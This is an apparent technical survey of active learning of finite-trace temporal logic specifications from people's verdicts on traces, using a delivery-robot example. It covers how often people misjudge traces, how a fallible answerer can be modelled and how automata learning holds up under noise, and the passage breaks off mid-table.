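# Active learning of temporal specifications when human answers are wrong or inconsistent

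## How does a learner find a temporal specification by asking questions, and what does it assume about the answers?

A temporal specification is a precise statement of what must or must not happen during an execution, such as that the robot delivers whatever it picks up, or that the door stays locked until someone has the key. Engineers write these statements in temporal logic and use them to verify programs, monitor running systems and plan robot behaviour. The formulas are short but easy to get wrong, especially for people without training in logic. Someone who could not write the formula can often still judge whether a single execution is acceptable. Active learning uses this ability. A program called the learner shows the person executions, asks whether each is acceptable, and keeps only the formulas that fit the answers, until all that remain have the same meaning.

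This works well when the verdicts are right. But people misread executions and sometimes change their minds halfway through, and most of these learners aren't designed to handle that. The effect of an error depends on how the learner uses the answer, so this section explains that first.

### Traces, formulas and a delivery robot

A trace is a finite sequence of steps that records which basic facts hold at each step of an execution. For a delivery robot, we can use two facts, p (the robot picks something up) and d (the robot delivers something). The three-step trace p,d,p records a pickup, then a delivery, then another pickup. Both facts can hold at the same step, and neither holds at an idle step. A delivery can come before any pickup, because the robot may start its shift with a parcel on board.

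Linear temporal logic on finite traces (LTLf) describes such sequences with ordinary logical connectives and a few temporal operators. A formula holds or fails at each step of a trace, and the trace satisfies the formula if the formula holds at the first step.

- X φ (next) holds if there is a next step and φ holds there. At the last step X φ fails, whatever φ is.
- φ U ψ (until) holds if ψ holds now or at some later step of the trace, and φ holds at every step before that one.
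- F φ (eventually) holds if φ holds now or at some later step.
- G φ (always) holds if φ holds now and at every step up to the end.

A formula is evaluated only on the steps in the trace, so F d is false if the trace ends without a delivery, even if one was likely to follow. Over infinite time, G F d (deliveries never cease) and F G d (from some point on, every step is a delivery) mean different things. On a finite trace with at least one step, both mean that d holds at the last step.

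The other surprise is vacuous truth. The formula p → F d means that if there is a pickup at this step, a delivery happens at this step or later. If there is no pickup at this step, the formula is automatically true. So G(p → F d), "every pickup has a delivery at the same step or later", is true of a robot that never picks anything up, including one that does nothing at all.

The running example has four candidate formulas and six traces. The intended formula, meaning the one the person wants, is C. It allows the robot to stand idle all day but requires it to deliver whatever it picks up. In the table, 1 means that the formula accepts the trace and 0 means that it rejects it.

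| Candidate | In words | t1: d | t2: p | t3: idle | t4: p,d,p | t5: d,p,d | t6: d,p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A = F d | a delivery happens | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B = F(p ∧ F d) | some pickup has a delivery with it or after it | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| C = G(p → F d) | every pickup has a delivery with it or after it | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| D = ¬d U p | a pickup happens, and no delivery comes before it | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

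The entry for C on t4 is 0. A delivery follows the first pickup at the second step, but the pickup at the third step has no delivery with it, and the trace ends there. One unserved pickup is enough to violate the "always" in C. B requires only some pickup with a delivery, and the first pickup has one, so B accepts the same trace.

### Two kinds of question

The field's two standard questions come from Dana Angluin's 1987 work on learning finite automata. In a membership query, the learner presents one trace and asks whether it is acceptable. In an equivalence query, the learner presents a formula and asks whether it is exactly right, and the answer is either yes or a trace on which the formula is wrong. Equivalence queries give the learner far more information but are much harder to answer.

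A learner's hypothesis class is the set of formulas it can consider, here A to D. The hard version space is the set of those formulas that agree with every answer so far, and it is called "hard" because one disagreement removes a formula. A membership query is worth asking only if its answer could remove a formula, so its trace must be a distinguishing trace, one that at least one remaining candidate accepts and another rejects.

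In a run without errors, the learner begins with t1, the only one of the six traces that splits the four candidates evenly. The person wants C, which accepts a lone delivery, so they answer yes. The learner eliminates B and D because they reject t1. Asking about t2 or t5 wouldn't help, since A and C agree on both, but they differ on t3, t4 and t6. The learner asks about t3, the idle trace. The person says yes, which eliminates A and leaves C.

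The learner settled on C after two answers, both about traces with no pickup, on which C holds only vacuously. If it had happened to ask first about t3, the trace in which the robot does nothing, it could have finished after one question, because only C accepts that trace. That would be efficient, but the whole result would then depend on one answer about an idle robot.

### A learner that needs only verdicts

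Roy and Huang (2026) present the most developed version of this procedure for LTLf in *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries*. They do not use equivalence queries because they do not expect a non-expert to be able to tell whether a formula captures exactly what he or she means. Most of their learner is designed to handle millions of candidates instead of four.

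The learner starts by collecting verdicts on a small sample of traces, ten in the experiments. It then enumerates formulas by size. A formula's size is the number of nodes in its syntax tree, counting a negated fact as one node, so F d has size 2, ¬d U p has size 3, and B and C both have size 5. The learner builds larger formulas out of smaller ones and skips some redundant forms, such as F F φ. A formula enters the version space only if it agrees with every verdict so far, and the smallest formula in the version space becomes the hypothesis.

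Next the learner picks a rival from the version space. Roy and Huang tried several orders: smallest first, closest to the hypothesis in behaviour first, farthest first, and a "split" order that starts with rivals whose distinguishing trace divides the version space most evenly.

The learner then looks for a trace that distinguishes the hypothesis from its rival. It first scans a pool of at most 5,000 short traces, and if that fails it searches systematically by formula progression. After each step, progression rewrites a formula into what the rest of the trace must satisfy. After a pickup, C becomes "F d, and C from here on"; a delivery then satisfies F d and leaves only C. The search progresses both formulas along the same steps and stops at the first point where, if the trace ended there, one formula would accept it and the other would reject it. If the search runs out of possibilities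 without finding such a point, the two formulas are equivalent, and the learner discards the rival without asking the person.

Otherwise the person gives a verdict on the trace. The hypothesis and its rival predict opposite verdicts, so either answer refutes one of them. If the hypothesis is refuted, the rival replaces it. The learner then deletes every formula in the version space that disagrees with the verdict. When a whole round of comparisons produces no question, the learner moves on to formulas of the next size and checks them against all the verdicts so far.

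On the running example, leaving out the initial sample, this comes to the same run as before. At size 2 the learner has only A. At size 3 D arrives, t1 separates the two, and the yes removes D. At size 5 B never gets in, because it rejects t1, while C does. The shortest trace with at least one step that separates A from C is the idle trace, and the second yes makes C the hypothesis. (Where any sequence counts as a trace, the learner would in fact ask about the empty trace, an execution with no steps at all, which C accepts and A rejects. One may wonder what a person would make of that question.)

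Everything that makes this procedure fast also makes an answer final. The deletion is permanent, and the answer continues to affect the search because it determines which larger formulas ever become candidates.

### The guarantee and its premise

Call two formulas equivalent if they accept exactly the same traces, and write |H/≡| for the number of groups of equivalent formulas in the hypothesis class H. Roy and Huang prove that the learner asks at most |H/≡| − 1 questions after the initial sample and ends with a formula equivalent to the intended one. They assume that the intended formula is in H, that the search finds a distinguishing trace for every pair of non-equivalent formulas, and that the learner compares its hypothesis with all rivals.

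The proof assumes that every verdict comes from the intended formula, so that formula's group never leaves the version space. Each question separates the hypothesis from a rival, so each answer removes at least one of the |H/≡| − 1 wrong groups, and the learner asks at most that many questions. The learner stops only when all remaining formulas are equivalent. The intended formula is still among them, so they are all equivalent to it.

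For the four candidates in the running example, the bound is three questions, and the run took two. For large classes the bound is very loose, because a single answer usually eliminates many formulas. A learner that halved five million candidates with each answer would have one left after about 22 questions.

The theorem does not list correct answers among its conditions because the definition of a membership query already assumes them. The query returns 1 exactly when the trace satisfies the intended formula, so a person's mistaken verdict does not count as an answer to it. Without this assumption, the proof fails at its first sentence. The later steps still hold, so the learner still removes something with every answer and still stops, but the proof no longer guarantees anything about the result.

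### How many questions it takes

Roy and Huang tested the learner on 36 intended formulas. Twenty use three basic facts, have sizes from 2 to 7, and apply to "free" traces, in which any sequence of events may occur. The other sixteen belong to four small simulated environments: an office grid with coffee, mail and plants, a taxi that fetches a passenger, and two layouts of a room with a key and a locked door. For these, the learner may ask only about traces the environment can produce. They ran each formula with five random seeds, for a total of 100 free runs and 80 environment runs.

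Under the exhaustive rule, where the learner compares its hypothesis with every rival, all 180 runs succeeded, regardless of the order in which it considered them. With smallest-first ordering, the free runs took 16.2 questions on average, including ten from the initial sample, with a range of 10 to 32. The average rose with the size of the formula, from 10.6 questions at size 2 to 20.9 at size 7, where the learner searched up to 5.1 million formulas. Comparing only the first three rivals saved little and made the learner less reliable. It found the intended formula in 92 of the 100 free runs and half of the environment runs. With closest-first ordering, it succeeded in only 64 of the free runs, because the first three rivals were often rewordings of the hypothesis.

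The environment runs took 12.5 questions on average. The paper describes this count as including ten initial traces, and so reports 2.5 follow-up questions. But individual runs range from 5 to 21 questions, and a run that starts with ten cannot total five. Probably random executions in a small environment often repeat and the paper counts each distinct trace once, though it does not say so. In that case, the average number of follow-up questions is higher than 2.5.

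In an environment, the criterion for success is also weaker, because the learner has to match the intended formula only on traces that can occur there. In the taxi world, "the passenger arrives" and "the passenger boards and then arrives" count as the same specification, since nobody arrives without boarding. A and B in the running example would also count as the same if the robot always started empty, because t1, t5 and t6 could not occur and A and B agree on the other three traces.

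Two other features of the set-up make the learner look better than it is. The experiments capped formula size at one above the true size, which nobody would know in practice. The teacher was a program that evaluated the intended formula on each trace, so its answers were always correct.

The learner can also ask for hints in plain language, such as whether something required is missing. Roy and Huang illustrate this with another delivery robot, whose intended formula is stricter than C and requires a delivery at a later step after each pickup, with no second pickup in between. The user's remark that an object should be delivered after a pickup becomes the partial requirement G(p → F d), which is C itself, and reduces the run from 20 questions to 16. Across the benchmarks, correct hints saved up to 16% of the questions, while incorrect ones could exclude the intended formula if the learner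 used them to restrict its search. An optional last stage tests the final hypothesis on fresh random traces and also relies on the person's verdicts.

### Earlier learners

The first active learner for LTLf used only equivalence queries. Camacho and McIlraith (2019), in *Learning Interpretable Models Expressed in Linear Temporal Logic*, used a SAT solver, a program that finds variable assignments that make a logical formula true, to compute a smallest LTLf formula consistent with the examples so far. The learner proposes that formula to the teacher. If it is wrong, the teacher supplies a counterexample, and the learner adds it to the examples and runs the solver again. Someone who wants C and sees the proposal F d would have to notice the error and come up with a counterexample, such as the idle trace.

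In return, the method needs few examples. It learned each of six small formulas from five to eleven examples, whereas a set of examples that identifies the corresponding automaton contains 22 to 42. The number of queries is at most exponential in the size of the formula, compared with a doubly exponential bound for learning the automaton.

This learner depends on its teacher at two points. If the teacher mistakenly accepts a proposed formula, the run ends at once. A mistaken counterexample stays in the set of examples permanently, and every later proposal has to fit it. The mistake may never be detected. Camacho and McIlraith show that some LTLf formula fits any set of examples in which no trace carries both labels, so a wrong label does not produce a contradiction by itself. The solver instead finds a different formula, probably often a larger one. Camacho and McIlraith also used a simulated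 teacher, and they call the lack of any explicit treatment of noisy data an obvious restriction of their work.

Linard and Tůmová (2020), in *Active Learning of Signal Temporal Logic Specifications*, applied the idea to signal temporal logic, which describes quantities that vary over time, such as a robot's position. As Roy and Huang describe the method, the learner grows a decision tree, generates signals to ask about, and measures how far its hypothesis is from the target. It queries the system under test, not a person. Correct answers are safer to assume in this setting because the learner is trying to describe the system's behavior, and each response is an observation of that behavior. A person's answer is only indirect evidence of what the person wants, which nobody can observe.

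The learner closest to ordinary users is LtlTalk, which Gavran, Darulova and Majumdar (2020) built in *Interactive Synthesis of Temporal Specifications from Examples and Natural Language* for a simulated robot that moves about a grid and picks up coloured shapes. The user describes a task in words and demonstrates it once. LtlTalk then computes candidate formulas, five by default, shows the robot acting in a way that fits only one of the two top-ranked formulas, and asks whether this is what the user meant. Each answer removes candidates until one is left. Over ten tasks with five runs each, LtlTalk recovered the intended formula in 38 of 50 runs, with an average of 2.4 questions per task. Without questions, the top-ranked candidate would have been right in 15.

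With so few candidates and questions, a single verdict can decide the outcome. LtlTalk also relies on the user before it has asked anything. From the one demonstration it infers what the user would reject, on the principle that nobody demonstrates more than necessary: if a shorter version had done the job, the user would have stopped there. So it marks every proper prefix of the demonstration as unacceptable. Suppose someone wants B, "pick something up and deliver it", and demonstrates p, d and then a moment of idling. The prefix p,d already satisfies B. LtlTalk files it as a negative example, and B is gone before the first question. (C lies outside its range altogether, because LtlTalk is meant for one-off tasks and leaves out specifications that a robot can satisfy by doing nothing.)

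Gavran and colleagues claim some tolerance for user mistakes, but only in how LtlTalk interprets later commands. LtlTalk turns each learned task into a grammar rule for understanding those commands, and a probabilistic model gradually demotes rules whose results users do not choose. LtlTalk has no similar way to handle wrong verdicts on distinguishing traces. Roy and Huang's learner, six years later, has no way to handle them either, and they list a study with human users and noisy labels as future work.

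## How often do people misjudge traces, and which mistakes do they make?

None of the learners described so far can recover from a person's wrong verdict, so it matters how often people give one. This is hard to measure because a researcher can't tell that a verdict is wrong without knowing what the person really wants. Some researchers get around this by giving people a formula and asking whether a trace satisfies it. Others ask whether everything a formula permits would be safe. A few assign people a task to treat as their own wish and have them judge a robot's attempts at it. Only the assigned task comes close to what a learner's user does, and it has produced the least data. An error rate from one of these tasks can't be used to estimate the rate for another.

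### Matching a trace to a formula

Most of the evidence comes from a series of surveys that began at Brown University. In *Little Tricky Logic*, Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) questioned students and researchers about linear temporal logic (LTL), in the version where traces go on forever. They used the first round, with 90 students, to collect misunderstandings, and later rounds to test for them. In 2021, 57 students from an applied logic course and 29 researchers with some experience of LTL took part. In 2022, 11 more students from the course explained their answers aloud on a video call.

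Each trace question showed a formula and a sequence of states, such as which lights on a panel were on, and asked whether the sequence satisfied the formula. Other questions asked people to translate a formula into English or to write a formula for an English sentence.

A follow-up study by Greenman, Prasad and colleagues, *Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic*, also covered the finite-trace logic used for the delivery robot. They surveyed students from two years of a British course on self-programming agents, and researchers connected with a symposium on finite-trace logic. They also surveyed American students of embedded systems, first when the students had only a textbook to learn from and again after a lecture. The table gives the share of wrong answers in both studies.

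| Participants | Traces | Match a trace to a formula | Put a formula into English | Write a formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 57 logic students, 2021 | infinite | 12% | 23% | 47% |
| 29 researchers, 2021 | infinite | 3% | 15% | 28% |
| 11 logic students, 2022 | infinite | 14% | 24% | 47% |
| 31 embedded-systems students, before the lecture | infinite | 27% | 48% | 66% |
| 24 embedded-systems students, after the lecture | infinite | 20% | 39% | 63% |
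| 22 British students, 2023 | finite | 2% | 16% | 21% |
| 18 British students, 2024 | finite | 3% | 16% | 25% |
| 24 symposium researchers, 2023 | finite | 8% | 20% | 34% |

The first three figures for matching traces count only the mistakes that Greenman and colleagues could classify, so the true rates may be higher. Comparisons down a column are also rough because the questions differed between surveys.

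Comparisons along a row are safer, and in every row people made the fewest mistakes when they judged a trace. This supports the premise of learning from verdicts, but the error rate for judging traces still ranges from 2% to 27%. The British students had recently had lectures and homework on temporal logic, and their survey opened with five practice questions about why a trace fails a formula. The symposium researchers did worse than these students, possibly because they had 15 minutes at a conference to fill in the form. The 2021 students read their traces as rows of letters in brackets, and 13 of the answers showed confusion about this notation.

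A typical user of a learner would know less logic than any participant in the table, which should raise the error rate, but wouldn't have to read a formula, which should lower it. These results don't show which effect is larger. Even the best rate in the table would cause trouble. Roy and Huang's learner needs about 16 answers per formula, so if each answer independently had a 2% chance of being wrong, about one run in four would contain at least one error.

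### Misunderstandings that a labeller could share

Greenman and colleagues call any wrong answer a mistake, including one caused by tiredness or a slip of the mouse, and call a wrong idea that produces wrong answers a misconception. Slips are independent errors, so a learner that asks again may get the right answer, but misconceptions lead to persistent errors, which the person tends to repeat. The surveys mostly catalogued misconceptions about formulas, some of which also affect people who never see a formula.

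In temporal logic, x U y ("x until y") is false if y never happens, but many people think it also allows x to go on forever without y. In the first study, this misconception accounts for 40 of the 82 classified mistakes in matching traces. Half of the 2021 students and nine of the eleven who talked aloud showed it.

In the running example, D (¬d U p) rejects the idle trace t3, and someone who reads "until" loosely would accept it. However, a labeller who accepts t3 is not necessarily making an error. They may be thinking "no deliveries until you've picked something up" and be happy with an idle robot. Their answers are then right, but they want a weaker formula than D. A learner that considers only A to D would ask them about t1 (no), then t2 (yes), and settle on D without ever showing them the idle trace.

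A less common misreading of "x until y" is that x must stop when y arrives. The logic doesn't require this, but English sometimes suggests it. *Eventually, Understanding* (Prasad, Greenman and colleagues, 2026) contrasts a robot that won't leave its dock until its battery is full with a robot whose motor is on until it reaches its destination. Most people would expect the motor to turn off on arrival. If a labeller wants that, the intended formula has to include it explicitly.

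People also add an "always" or an "eventually" that the formula doesn't contain, or overlook one that it does. These confusions produced 18 of the 82 classified mistakes in the first study, and 24 mistakes among the embedded-systems students before their lecture. The same mistake could happen with the delivery robot on t4 (p,d,p), where the first parcel arrives and the second does not. Someone who wants C, but checks only whether the robot can pick up and deliver once, may say yes at the second step.

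Not every confusion of this sort would cause labelling mistakes. In the follow-up, 14 people who were asked to write "red is on exactly once" wrote a formula meaning that at some point red is on and then stays off, which allows any number of earlier red steps. If shown a trace with two red steps, most of them would surely have noticed that red was on more than once.

Some people overlook that a "whenever" formula holds if its condition never occurs. Under one formula in the first study, whenever red is on, it is off at the next step and on again at the step after. Eight people translated this as "red blinks forever". That is right once red has come on, but the formula also holds if red never comes on. Greenman and colleagues suspect a kind of confirmation bias. They think people might have avoided the error if they had also had to give one trace that satisfies the formula and one that doesn't.

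A similar formula in the finite-trace survey is even easier to misread. It requires every red step to be followed by another red step two steps later, so a finite trace can satisfy it only if red never comes on. Seven answers instead described a blinking light and added that the trace must have at least three states.

These people were picturing the situation the rule is about. Someone who wants every parcel delivered may picture parcels too, and then be unsure how to judge t3, the day without any. The surveys didn't test this, because they showed participants a formula. It would be worth testing, since the learner in the first section reached C through a verdict on t3.

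The three groups in the finite-trace survey made only eleven errors in matching traces. Five concerned the length of the trace, five came from the loose reading of "until", and one came from the reading in which x has to stop. People used to infinite traces forget that there may be no next step. One formula meant that red is on and it is not the case that blue is on next. Four answers stated that blue must be off in the second state, though the trace may stop after the first.

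For the delivery robot, the awkward case is again t4, which ends on a pickup and which C rejects. A viewer who thinks the trace is a clip from a longer day could reasonably assume that the delivery will come later. How the software presents the ending probably matters a good deal here.

### Checking everything a formula permits

The most discouraging results in this literature come from a different task. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL*, showed 62 adults the starting position of a simple capture-the-flag game and a specification in signal temporal logic. Participants could answer that the specification was valid, meaning that every plan satisfying it would win the game for the blue team, that no plan could satisfy it, or that it allowed plans in which blue loses. Each person judged 30 cases from a pool of 60 and earned money for correct answers.

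In the study by Siu and colleagues, mean accuracy was 45%, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Half of the cases in the pool were valid, so answering "valid" every time would have scored about 50%. Participants leaned toward that answer, and were usually right about valid specifications and usually wrong about those that let blue lose. People more familiar with formal methods did somewhat better (a rank correlation of 0.28). Neither the specification's complexity nor its format (formula, indented English or decision tree) had a significant effect on accuracy. Confidence was almost the same for right and wrong answers. In 2024, Hurley and colleagues reported higher accuracy on validation with signal temporal logic, 65% with a standard deviation of 15 points.

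Participants in these experiments had to imagine all the plans that a formula allows and look for a bad one among them. This task is closer to an equivalence query than to a membership query, so neither 45% nor 65% should be used as the accuracy of a person who labels traces. The results are a good reason to do without equivalence queries, as Roy and Huang do.

If these findings hold for labellers too, a tendency to say yes would make wrong acceptances more common than wrong rejections. Labellers would also be as sure of their wrong answers as of their right ones, so a learner couldn't find the doubtful verdicts by asking how confident they are. Siu and colleagues also describe experiments with computer scientists trained in Z, another specification language, who fell back on everyday reasoning when a specification referred to things in the real world, as traces of a robot at work often do.

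### Judging a robot's attempts at an assigned task

*Interactive Robot Training for Non-Markov Tasks* (Shah, Wadhwania and Shah, 2020) tested conditions closer to those a learner really faces. Participants taught a robot to set a dinner table. Each person first gave two demonstrations. The robot then performed three executions, chosen because it was most uncertain whether they were acceptable given its current beliefs, and the person judged each one after it ended. Finally, the robot showed what it had learned in three test runs.

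Shah and colleagues assigned one of two tasks to each of 27 people, 15 of whom took part in person and 12 of whom controlled the robot remotely after the pandemic stopped in-person sessions. In the first task, given to 21 people, the dinner plate, small plate and bowl had to be placed in that order, with the fork and knife at any point. In the second, given to six, the bowl had to follow the dinner plate, the cutlery was optional and the small plate was forbidden.

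The robot ranked the intended formula first for 14 of the 21 people on the first task and for two of the six on the second. Its top-ranked formula was wrong by a single clause for another four people on the first task and another two on the second. The robot still set the table correctly in every test run. It can do this with a wrong formula, for instance one that is stricter than necessary, because following an extra rule still gives an acceptable table. The test runs are therefore weak evidence that the robot learned the intended formula.

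Shah and colleagues don't report how many of the 81 verdicts were wrong. They knew the correct formula for each task, so they could have checked every verdict against it, but their method assumes that the assessments are perfect. We can't infer the number of wrong verdicts from the failures either. Three questions may have been too few, since in their simulations, where every answer was correct, the learned beliefs kept improving as they added questions, up to the maximum of six. And with only six people on the second task, the lower success rate could easily be chance.

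A more recent experiment used people with essentially no knowledge of LTL. Prasad and colleagues describe a tool called PICK, in which a generative AI model proposes several formulas for an English sentence and the user classifies traces on which the formulas differ. For the study, the researchers took the candidate formulas from answers to the misconception surveys, so the wrong ones were formulas that somebody had believed. Participants needed a median of 13 classifications to choose among nine candidates, 10 to choose among seven, and 8 to choose among three.

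That is more than a hard version space would need, since two informative answers would always settle a choice among three. PICK can show two traces for each pair of formulas, one that only the first accepts and one that only the second accepts, which may explain part of the difference. The number of classifications measures effort, not accuracy. Prasad, Austen and colleagues report in another paper that PICK was a significant improvement over showing people the candidate expressions themselves. This agrees with the surveys, in which judging a trace was easier than working with a formula.

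### Are the learner's questions harder than random ones?

The traces on which plausible candidate specifications disagree may be the ones that people find hard to judge. In a classic 1992 example, Baum and Lang had a person label images of handwritten characters that a learning program had generated. Many of the images were hybrids that didn't look like any character.

Traces are different, because every sequence of pickups and deliveries is at least readable. But someone with a misconception is still likely to make more mistakes when the learner picks traces to separate formulas than when traces are picked at random. Suppose a person wants C but judges traces as if they wanted B. The two formulas agree on only three of the six traces (t2, t5 and t6), so this person judges a randomly chosen trace correctly half the time. They misjudge every trace that the learner picks to separate B from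 C.

In realistic settings the contrast can be far larger. When the learner stopped early in Roy and Huang's simulated environments, some of the resulting wrong formulas disagreed with the intended one on at most 0.2% of random executions. A person who had such a formula in mind would judge almost all random executions correctly but would misjudge any trace on which the two formulas disagree.

The effect may be the opposite for slips of attention. Roy and Huang's learner searches for short distinguishing traces first, and people have less to overlook in a short trace than in a long random one. But the shortest traces are often the strangest, such as the idle day or the execution with no steps.

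I would expect misconceptions to matter more than slips here, but the studies above can't settle it.

Shah, Wadhwania and Shah compared uncertain questions with random ones only in simulation, and all their human participants got uncertain ones. Greenman and colleagues chose their LTL survey questions to expose misconceptions, so they have no random traces for comparison either. They also warn that a small change to a trace might change people's answers.

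The number of questions may matter as well as their difficulty. Prasad, Austen and colleagues argue that a long series of questions, however simple, tires people and leads to errors. This is plausible, but they offer it as a design principle, not a measurement. Random questions are easier to answer, but a learner needs more of them, so if they are right, the extra questions would lead to some errors through fatigue.

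### Comparing two traces, and answering twice

If single verdicts are unreliable, the learner could show two traces and ask which is better. Shah, Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Formal Specifications from Membership and Preference Queries*, build on the claim that people mislabel comparisons less often than membership queries. This may well be true of traces, but none of the work they cite for it (by Palan, Burton and Phelps, each with colleagues) studies temporal-logic traces. Their own experiments show how comparisons can replace membership queries, and don't measure human mistakes.

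Another reason for doubt is specific to specifications. The method needs preferences that respect acceptability, meaning that nobody prefers an unacceptable trace to an acceptable one. Suppose someone who wants C compares the idle day t3 with t4, where the robot delivers one parcel and leaves another. Only t3 is acceptable. But people can rank traces by how much got done, which a formula like C doesn't measure. A robot that did half its work can easily look better to them than one that did nothing, and anyone who prefers t4 for that reason contradicts C.

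In *Choose, Don't Label*, Barnaby, Ding and colleagues (2026) call labelled examples "often error-prone" and instead let the user choose among a few descriptions of high-level program behaviour. For temporal specifications, such descriptions would bring back some of the ambiguity of words like "until".

The LTL surveys asked each person each trace question only once, so they don't show whether people would repeat their own verdict on the same trace. This matters for any learner meant to correct errors by asking again. The closest evidence is from the finite-trace survey, where ten people made the "exactly once" mistake in both the infinite and the finite version of the logic. But the two answers belonged to the same question, and participants could write "same" for the second, so this hardly counts as a repeated test.

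The embedded-systems students answered one set of trace questions before their lecture and another after it. Errors from wrongly assuming or overlooking an "always" fell from 13 to 1, and the belief that "next" also constrains the current step disappeared from the trace answers. Errors from reading "until" too loosely fell only from 15 to 9. The second set had different questions and fewer respondents, so this isn't a clean before-and-after comparison. It does suggest that a little teaching clears up some misconceptions, but that misreadings of "until" are harder to correct.

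## How can a fallible answerer be modelled?

To cope with wrong verdicts, a learner must assume something about how they arise, and the distinction between slips and misconceptions is too coarse for that. Bshouty (2017), in *Exact Learning from an Honest Teacher That Answers Membership Queries*, lists nine models of a fallible teacher. In each model, the teacher may or may not give the same answer when the learner repeats a question. For people who judge traces, we also need models of misreading, misunderstanding and comparison.

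### The models

Suppose the person wants C, "every pickup has a delivery with it or after it". The correct verdict on a trace t is C(t), which is 1 for yes and 0 for no.

- Independent flips: each time the person sees t, they answer 1 − C(t) with probability p and C(t) otherwise, whatever they said before. If p is 0.1 and they see the idle trace t3 ten times, they reject it about once.
- Persistent flips: chance decides only once per trace, again with probability p of an error, and the person then sticks to the answer. Someone who rejected t3 at first sight goes on rejecting it.
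- Trace-dependent errors: the probability of an error is p(t), perhaps 2% for the lone delivery t1 and 40% for t4 (p,d,p), which ends on an unserved pickup.
- Misread traces: the person sees some other trace t′ in place of t and correctly answers C(t′). Someone who overlooks the last pickup in t4 says yes.
- Structured misunderstanding: the person answers as another formula would, for instance B(t), "some pickup has a delivery with it or after it". They accept t4 and reject t1 and t3.
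- Bounded errors: at most m answers are wrong, but they can be any m. With m = 1, the error may fall on whichever of the six traces does the most damage.
- "Not sure" answers: the person declines to judge some traces, perhaps t3, and judges the rest correctly.
- Noisy comparisons: the person sees two traces and prefers t to t′ with probability 1/(1 + e^(−β(u(t) − u(t′)))), the logistic choice rule. Here u is how much they value a trace and β is how consistently they choose. If u(t) = C(t) and β = 2, they prefer t3 to t4 in 88% of cases.

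The last column of the table assumes unlimited questions.

| Model | Asking again reveals | A different trace reveals | Can the learner identify C? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent flips | the right verdict, by majority, if p < ½ | another noisy verdict | yes, if p < ½ |
| Persistent flips | nothing | a fresh draw | if p < ½, and only against rivals that differ from C on infinitely many traces |
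| Trace-dependent errors (drawn afresh) | the right verdict only where p(t) < ½ | perhaps an easier case | yes, if p(t) < ½ everywhere |
| Misread traces (read afresh) | the right verdict, if most readings lead to it | less risk if the trace is shorter | yes, if misreadings are rare |
| Structured misunderstanding | the same verdict | more support for the wrong formula | no |
| At most m errors | the right verdict after 2m + 1 askings, unless errors persist | evidence that the same m errors can't all spoil | yes; if errors persist, every rival must differ from C on at least 2m + 1 traces |
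| "Not sure" | perhaps an answer, unless the doubt persists | perhaps an answer | yes, if the person judges at least one distinguishing trace for each rival |
| Noisy comparisons | how far apart the two traces are in value | where another trace ranks | yes, if u depends only on acceptability and C accepts some traces and rejects others |

Independent errors are easier to handle than persistent ones. According to *Near-optimal Bayesian Active Learning with Correlated and Noisy Tests* (2016), a learner that can repeat a test with independent outcomes in effect has a noise-free problem, whereas persistent noise is much less understood.

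The condition on persistent flips matters because two formulas can differ on a single trace. Let C′ be the same as C except that it rejects t3, the trace with a single idle step. (In LTLf, C′ is C ∧ (p ∨ d ∨ X true).) Among traces with at least one step, only t3 separates C from C′, so if the person always answers wrongly about t3, no other question can correct the error. But A and C differ on infinitely many traces, so a learner can outweigh a few wrong answers by asking about other traces.

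A person who misreads what the robot did can seem biased toward yes even if they aren't. At each step the robot may be idle, pick up, deliver, or do both. Suppose a person misreads one step in ten and is equally likely to see any of the other three possibilities. C rejects the lone pickup t2 but accepts all three alternatives, so the person wrongly accepts t2 10% of the time. They wrongly reject t1 or t3 only if they mistake it for a lone pickup, which happens 3.3% of the time.

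Some of the models in Bshouty's list limit the proportion of wrong answers rather than their number. This limit can apply only to the total or after every answer. With 20 questions and a 10% limit, the first two answers may both be wrong under the first rule, but the first nine must be right under the second. The second rule is convenient for proofs but doesn't suit beginners, who may well make most of their mistakes while getting used to the display. Bshouty's list also includes one-sided errors. If a person sometimes accepts a bad trace but never rejects a good one, every "no" is reliable, and the learner can safely use it to delete formulas.

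No method that uses only the answers can correct a structured misunderstanding, because someone who wants C but judges by B gives exactly the same answers as someone who wants B. The learner needs other evidence. In *CEDAR* (2026), a language model answers the membership queries, and an algorithm called CAPAL corrects systematic errors using executions that fail to reach the goal.

If people value only acceptability, they are equally likely to choose either of two acceptable traces, or either of two unacceptable ones. Comparisons therefore cannot distinguish a formula that accepts every trace from one that rejects every trace. If people also value the amount of work done, u no longer matches C, and the learner again faces a structured misunderstanding.

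All eight models assume that the person wants the same formula throughout. Drift, where the intended formula changes, needs a separate model, and Bshouty lists realistic models of targets that change over time as an open problem.

### Random and structured errors in automata learning

*Analyzing Robustness of Angluin's L\* Algorithm in Presence of Noise* (Khmelnitsky, Haddad and colleagues, 2022) compares several forms of error. It uses finite automata, which read a sequence one letter at a time, move between a fixed number of states, and accept or reject the sequence depending on the state they end in. Every LTLf formula has an equivalent automaton, whose letters are the combinations of facts that can hold at a step.

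They generated random automata with 10 to 50 states and 3 to 20 letters. The journal version, by Ye, Khmelnitsky and colleagues (2024), gives 20 to 60 states for the same main results. For each automaton they built a noisy device that answers membership queries with some errors, then ran an optimised version of Angluin's L\* learner on it.

In each round, the learner builds an automaton from the answers so far and compares it with the device on random words. If it finds a disagreement, it adds a state and starts the next round. It stops when a comparison finds no disagreement, or after 250 rounds. By the paper's formula, a comparison uses up to about 1,200 words in the first round and up to about 36,000 in the last.

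The distance between two devices is the probability that they classify a random word differently, where the words average 99 letters. Khmelnitsky and colleagues define the information gain as the distance from the original automaton to the noisy device, divided by the distance from the original to the learned automaton. A gain above 1 means that the learner removed some of the noise, and a gain below 1 means that it increased the error.

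They tested three forms of error. In the first, the device flips the verdict on a word with a fixed probability. In the second, the misreading model, it changes each letter with a small probability and classifies the altered word. In the third, it follows a counting rule in which each letter has a whole-number weight. The device then accepts every word that the original accepts, plus every word whose letter weights and a starting value add up to zero or less.

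For the delivery robot, a person would follow such a rule if they wanted C but also accepted any day with at least as many deliveries as pickups. They would wrongly accept t6 (d,p), where the numbers match but the parcel picked up is never delivered.

| Form of error | Wrong answers from the device | Words the learned automaton gets wrong | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flipped verdicts | 1% | 12.6% | 0.07 |
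| | 0.5% | 4.4% | 0.11 |
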